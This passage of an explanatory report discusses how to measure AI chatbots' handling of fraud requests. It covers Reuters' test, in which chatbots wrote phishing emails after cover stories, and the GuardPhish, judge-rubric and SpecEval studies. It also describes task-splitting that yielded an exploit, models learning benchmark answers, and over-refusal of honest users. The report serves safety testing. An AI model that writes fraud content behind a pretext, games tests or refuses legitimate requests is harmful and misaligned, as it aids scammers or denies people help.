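An error rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 wrongful refusals among the 99,900 honest requests. For at least half of all refusals to go to fraudsters, the policy could wrongly refuse no more than about 0.09% of honest requests. To support a claim that the error rate is that low, the policy would have to handle more than 3,300 honest test requests without a single wrongful refusal.

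Comparing two versions of a policy also takes large samples. A tester needs about 2,300 honest requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 2% to 1%. Even for a single version, 100 fraudulent test requests give only a rough estimate. If the model stops 90 of them, the true share of such requests it stops could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

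The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 answers, but they cover only 30 situations. If the model handles all of them correctly, the rule of three supports the claim that its error rate on new situations is below about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

### What Reuters found, and how the companies responded

The six chatbots in Reuters' 2025 test were ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. The reporters worked with Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, who sent some of the resulting emails to the 108 older volunteers.

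The five chatbots that complied after persuasion or a cover story differed in how often they did so. When reporters asked for messages posing as the US tax authority or a major bank, all the bots they tried refused at first. ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI wrote them when given a cover story. The same four gave detailed advice on running a fraud campaign from start to finish. In another test, ChatGPT and Meta AI refused to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote it in new sessions, while Claude and Gemini refused every time.

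Gemini was less consistent elsewhere. On the same day, two reporters gave it similar requests with the same kind of cover story, and it refused one and helped with the other. It also suggested the best hours for emailing older people.

These results are good evidence that chatbot safeguards in 2025 were easy to bypass. They can't be used to rank the chatbots, because Reuters describes examples and doesn't give refusal rates. Most of the requests also made the deception obvious, so they test an easier decision than A or B. The reporters weren't looking for over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused everything would have come out best.

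The companies' responses varied:

- Google retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but declined to describe the changes.
- Anthropic said that phishing violates its policy and that it suspends or bans accounts it catches.
- OpenAI pointed to its models' refusals and its investigators, but declined to comment on the test results.
- Meta called the problem an industry-wide challenge and said it continues to test its models.
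- xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond.

Google's response was the most direct, but without figures on how often Gemini refuses honest requests, nobody outside the company can tell whether the retrained model also began refusing to help people who had received a suspicious email. Dave Willner, who used to lead OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that safeguards against fraud often block honest requests and let fraudulent ones through. He described three layers: filters that check the prompt, the model's own training, and filters that check the answer. A provider that finds an error needs to know which layer caused it, because retraining the model won't fix an overcautious filter.

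### Models that recognise phishing and write it anyway

In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla (2026) compared models' ability to recognise phishing requests with what they write in response. They collected 70,015 prompts about fake websites, emails, text messages and phone calls, roughly half of them requests for phishing. Five open-weight models labelled the prompts by majority vote, and five security experts settled 2,889 doubtful cases. Mishra and colleagues then gave 800 prompts, 200 for each channel, to eight open-weight models and counted how often the output was ready to use in an attack.

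The table shows the five models used in both stages. The first two columns come from the labelling, and the last two from the writing test.

| Model | Phishing prompts recognised | Honest prompts wrongly flagged | Usable phishing emails | Usable phone scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 99% | 21% | 89% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 99% | 6% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 6% | 80% | 88% |
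| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 5% | 46% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 26% | 4% | 20% |

Phi-3 recognised nearly every phishing prompt and still wrote usable material for about nine in ten of those asking for emails or phone scripts. Asking a model whether a request is fraudulent is therefore a poor test of whether it will comply.

The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. In the labelling stage, the models had a list of the signs of phishing and instructions to treat uncertain prompts as phishing. They had neither when they wrote. The study also measured each model's recognition against labels the model had helped to choose. The most striking result, a 98.5% success rate for phone scripts, came from Vicuna 13B, which wasn't one of the labelling models, so it isn't evidence of a gap. All eight models are small or old by current standards, though Uppaal and colleagues found a similar mismatch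 in GPT-5.4.

Mishra and colleagues propose using a small classifier to block phishing prompts before they reach the model. Their best classifier was 98.27% accurate on prompts it had not been trained on. If it were equally accurate on fraudulent and honest prompts, it would block 98 of the 100 fraudulent requests in the earlier example, but also about 1,730 honest ones.

The dataset also has a flaw. GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing prompts for websites, emails and texts, while Grok wrote the legitimate prompts, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell the two models' styles apart. Having a single writer produce matched pairs of phishing and legitimate prompts would have ruled this out.

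### Who grades the answers

People can't read every answer in a test with thousands of runs, so testers usually have another model grade the answers. Li and colleagues checked these grading models against human verdicts on 236 responses. Specialised safety classifiers and models with general grading instructions matched the human verdicts between 69% and 87% of the time.

The researchers then gave the judge a separate rubric for each prompt. Each rubric lists the specific harms an answer could cause and exceptions that the judge must not count as harmful. Eight further questions produce a usefulness score from 0 to 3. With these rubrics, the model Hy3 agreed with the humans 95.34% of the time, up from 87.29%. Two other judges also improved, to about 90%. Hy3 had written the rubrics, which may explain part of its lead.

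A rubric for a lesson based on request C might count an answer as harmful if it explains how to use the stolen code or supplies replies to every objection. The caller's request for the code would not count as harmful. The rubric might score usefulness by whether the notes mark the warning signs and whether two colleagues could read the dialogue aloud.

Even a 5% error rate in the judge matters when the model rarely fails. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That would produce about 50 false failures, five times the number of real ones. People should therefore recheck every answer the judge flags, plus a sample of those it passes.

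The separate usefulness score showed differences that a safety score alone would miss. GPT-OSS-120B gave few unsafe answers, but its usefulness score was mostly below 1.5 because it often refused without offering anything else. Qwen3.6-27B scored above 2 for usefulness, and its unsafe rate was mostly below 15%. But nearly all the prompts were harmful, so even the usefulness score doesn't measure over-refusal.

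Averages over many kinds of harm can also mislead. Three of the 11 models had similar overall unsafe rates, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear topics ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles fraud well.

### Do models follow their own published rules?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It split the documents into 118 statements, used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, and kept 20 prompts for each statement. Its main measure is how often a company's model follows the company's own rules, as judged by another copy of the same model. This is a minimal requirement, and no model met it fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. For GPT-4.1 and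 OpenAI's rules, the paper gives 79% in one place and 74% in another.

Some of these failures were errors by the judge models. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which someone responding to a cardiac arrest needs to know. Judges also differed in strictness, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured their own answers. A provider should therefore use judges from more than one company.

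The study's models and rules are out of date, and its averages give a statement about being engaging the same weight as one about illegal behaviour. The method would still be useful for dual-use messages, but someone would first have to write the missing rules, such as one on pretexting calls. Without that rule, a judge would have to guess the right answer to request C.

### What system cards report

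OpenAI draws its main safety tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings, and it responded more safely when users asked it to carry out fraud as an agent. OpenAI warns that the scores don't represent ordinary use, because it chose the cases for their difficulty. Its fixed set of prompts designed to defeat safeguards covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not fraud.

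Anthropic reported in the same month that Fable 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Its weaker result without a system prompt came mainly from questions about illegal drugs, where it often declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic grades these answers strictly to see more kinds of failure.

The two companies use different prompts and graders, so their scores aren't comparable. The most relevant measures are how often the model would write the long script in request C for an anonymous user and how often it would refuse the student in request A. The companies' headline figures include neither, but a provider could report both by publishing its results on matched pairs about fraud.

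### When a good score means little

A test can reward a model for reacting to alarming words. In GuardPhish, the labelling models often flagged harmless prompts that mentioned phishing, including one about how to recognise a fake shopping site address. If a tester uses such models to label the test prompts, a model that refuses a pensioner's question about a scam gets credit for being safe.

Published tests also stop working once developers train on them. A model may learn the right answer to each prompt without getting better at judging new ones. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts in its fixed set from an attacking model that it didn't use to produce training data. A provider can do something similar by keeping some matched pairs private and writing new ones regularly. If the model does much better on the published pairs than on the private ones, it has probably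 learned the published answers.

Counting refusals can also miss what the user received. In 12 of the hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra refused, Saebo and colleagues found working attack files or demonstrations that the models had already left in the workspace. An agent could similarly send nine messages for a fraudster before refusing to send the tenth.

The opposite error is to treat every answer as equally harmful, as a count of compliance does when it gives three sentences about rent the same weight as a week of live replies. Such a count also misses harm that builds up across harmless-looking answers. Outside testers hired by Anthropic split hacking tasks into requests that its policy allows, and in four sessions they ended up with a working exploit. A weaker model supplied the critical parts, and Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without help. Counts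 of refusals and compliance don't measure uplift, so they can't show whether Fable 5.1 added anything.

### Testing without real victims

Testers can measure some of that uplift without deceiving anybody. For request C, they could recruit volunteers to play the caller, giving half of them the model's script and the other half only public warnings and a search engine. Employees who agreed to take part would answer the calls, using invented codes in place of real ones. If the two groups of callers do equally well, the script adds little. The employees would be more suspicious than usual, but equally so with both groups, so the comparison would still be informative.

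Another model could play the employee, which is cheaper and allows thousands of calls. But a simulated employee may give in more easily than a person, or less easily, so the tester would first have to check its behaviour against some of the human calls.

Some questions can only be tested on people who don't know which message is fake. Heiding and Reuters' volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, which a Harvard ethics committee had approved. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining that the link was part of the study, and nobody gave up money or bank details. An employer can authorise a similar test of its own staff. Neither method would justify sending request A's text to real parents, because a frightened parent may pay or panic before seeing any explanation.

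A provider can also replay old requests from confirmed scammers' accounts to a new model and see which ones it refuses. Investigators should first have confirmed that each account belongs to a scammer. The provider can run the same test on requests from accounts it has good reason to believe belong to honest users, after removing names and other personal details. The confirmed scammers will be the ones who were easiest to catch, so the test will probably overstate how much fraud the new model stops.

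Before changing the policy for everyone, the provider can run the new version on current requests while users still get answers under the old one. This shows how many more people the model would refuse under the new policy, and reviewers can examine a sample of those refusals. If refusals would rise from 200 people a day to 2,000, the provider can find out who the additional 1,800 are before the change affects them.
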